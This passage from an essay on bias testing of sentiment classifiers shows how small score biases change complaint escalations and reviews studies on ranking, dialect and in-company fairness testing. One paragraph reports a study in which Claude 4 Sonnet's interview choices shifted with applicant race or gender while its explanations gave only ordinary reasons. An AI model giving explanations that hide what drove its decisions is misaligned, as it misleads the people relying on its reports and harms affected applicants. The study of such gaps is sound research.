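Suppose that a probe does measure a gap accurately, and that the same gap occurs in real messages. The harm then depends on what the company does with the scores. Imagine a complaints department that scores each message for anger from 0 to 1 and passes any message above 0.70 to a senior employee. A system with a bias scores one group's messages 0.03 too low, about as much as the largest average gender gap in the 2018 competition systems. If F(x) is the share of that group's messages that would score below x without the bias, the number of messages that lose their place is

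N × (F(0.73) − F(0.70)).

The table applies this to 10,000 messages that the bias affects. In the second and third rows, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Scores without the bias | Escalated without the bias | Escalated with the bias | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 |
| Clustered around 0.70 | 5,000 | 2,743 | 2,257 |
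| Clustered around 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the same bias, the group misses out on 300 escalations at one company, more than 2,000 at another and none at a third. A tester can't tell from the probe's sentences which case applies. For that, the tester needs the scores of the company's own messages, which its staff can easily plot.

The effect can be larger still if the department can handle only a fixed number of cases. Suppose two groups each send 5,000 messages, with scores clustered around 0.70 for the first group and, because of the bias, around 0.67 for the second. If the department handles the highest-scoring half of all messages, about 3,090 will come from the first group and 1,910 from the second. If it handles only the top 100, about 84 will come from the first group and 16 from the second, even though the average gap between the groups' scores is still 0.03.

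In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans tested ten language models on two tasks that involved allocating opportunities. They found that measures based on average gaps did not reliably capture differences in who was selected. For a system that ranks people, a tester should therefore count how many members of each group reach the top of the list.

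Counting how many applicants stay in the top ten can miss changes in their order. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a test of an applicant-ranking system with nine altered versions of the data. All nine passed on differences in scores and on how many applicants stayed in the top ten. Only the measures of ranking stability and quality raised concerns. Two of the nine versions fell below the standard for ranking quality, but the unaltered data did too, so not every concern was a sign of bias.

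### Harms outside the probe

A tester who solved all of these problems would still be measuring how a system treats text about a group, not text written by its members. The strongest reason to test text written by a group is the size of the errors on African American Vernacular English. The emotion detector SpanEmo made 350 more false detections per 1,000 texts with many features of the dialect than per 1,000 texts with few. In the complaints example with evenly spread scores, a bias of 0.03 changed the outcome for 30 of every 1,000 messages. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a company's system could pass a name-swapping test and still have a much larger problem handling the way its customers write.

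Katô and Miyao used software to estimate from the words in each tweet whether it was closer to African-American or white English, then compared a hate speech detector's performance on the two sets. They also measured how strongly the embeddings linked words typical of each set with hateful words, but this barely predicted the gap in performance, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.24. Testing how a system handles a dialect therefore requires running it on real text in that dialect and comparing its output with labels from people who understand the dialect.

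Most probes also stop after one message. In a customer service chat, a system that misses a customer's anger might send a cheerful reply, which could make the next message angrier. A small initial difference in treatment could then grow, or the second message might make the customer's feelings so obvious that the difference disappears. Testing isolated sentences can't show which of these would happen.

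People may also correct a biased score, ignore it or rely on it too much. Showing them the system's reasons may not help them notice the bias. Karvonen and Marks tested a scenario in which Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female applicants for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. They examined the 63 resumes for which its decision changed with the applicant's race or gender. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender, and all gave ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting the applicant. To measure how biased scores affect people's decisions, a researcher would have to give matched cases to the people who use the scores and compare what they decide.

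### Fairness testing inside companies

Companies are in the best position to run these tests, because they have the messages, the cut-offs and the decisions. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in the summer of 2024. The interviewees worked on four AI projects: sign language translation, models for the energy sector, language models in education, and facial recognition.

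Their testing was mostly improvised. Teams ran a model, looked at the results, adjusted the model and tried again. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, and the company's professional testers had only a small role. Some methods resembled a bias probe. One participant described altering images by changing people's shirts, positions and hands, and showing the system people with different skin tones. But several participants relied on general measures such as accuracy and precision to look for bias. One of them warned that accuracy can be misleading when a dataset is unbalanced, since a system can perform badly on a small group and still have a high overall score.

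The participants described practical obstacles more than disputes about what fairness means. They lacked time, suitable tools, colleagues experienced in this kind of testing, and data on underrepresented groups. One spoke of "great pressure to deliver quick results", which had left less room to examine bias. Several said that they had not fully tested how their models would respond to large changes in the data, such as different lighting. For a sentiment system, a similar change could be a new product that attracts customers who write differently.

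The interviews cover one company, and none of the four projects is described as a sentiment system, so other teams may test more thoroughly. But they will find little in the published research that is ready to use. In the studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, most methods had low to medium readiness for industry, and the studies focused less on individual fairness, which counterfactual pairs test, than on group fairness.
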